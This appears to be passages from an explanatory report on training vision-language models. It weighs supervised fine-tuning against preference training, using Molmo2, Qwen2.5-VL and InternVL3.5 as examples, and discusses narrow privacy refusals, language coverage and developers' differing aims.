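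SFT could plausibly teach such a rule, since LLaVA learned to refuse privacy-related requests from the VLGuard examples even when the privacy category was left out. Keeping the refusal narrow is harder. A model might have to decline "Who is this?" when only a face is visible, but still read a doctor's name badge when asked what it says. Preference pairs could help if the model declines both requests, or if its refusals sound accusing.

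The language a model answers in is another product choice that a ranking may not reflect. Clark and colleagues removed non-English questions and answers from their main human-written video dataset, so Molmo2's place in the human ranking is poor evidence of how well SFT would teach a model to reply in each user's own language.

Clark and colleagues wrote in 2026 that little is known about the training methods or data of the strongest closed video models, so we can't infer how these models were trained. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place in Clark and colleagues' ranking might come from preference training, better demonstrations, a larger model or all of these.

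### Why a developer's choice is weak evidence

New models usually change in several ways at once. For Qwen2.5-VL, the Qwen Team increased the pre-training data from 1.2 trillion to about 4 trillion tokens, trained a redesigned image encoder from scratch and changed how the model represents time in videos (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). An improvement over Qwen2-VL is therefore weak evidence of DPO's value. Likewise, *InternVL3.5* reports a 16.0% gain in overall reasoning over InternVL3, but this compares two generations of models rather than the same model before and after Cascade RL.

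A model that stops at SFT can still be influenced indirectly by preference training. For Molmo2's human-written video questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers from captions, and annotators accepted or refined them. If preference training shaped Claude's tone and level of detail, Molmo2 could have picked up some of both by imitating those answers. A VLM can also inherit such habits from the language model it starts with.

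Developers also have aims that a buyer or a smaller team may not share. Ai2 wanted to let other researchers reproduce its models without relying on closed VLMs, which favours a simple recipe with published data. The Qwen Team wanted one model to extract data from invoices, follow videos lasting hours and operate a phone. A company that only needs invoice totals has no reason to copy a preference stage meant for a general assistant unless its own SFT model makes mistakes that the stage could fix.
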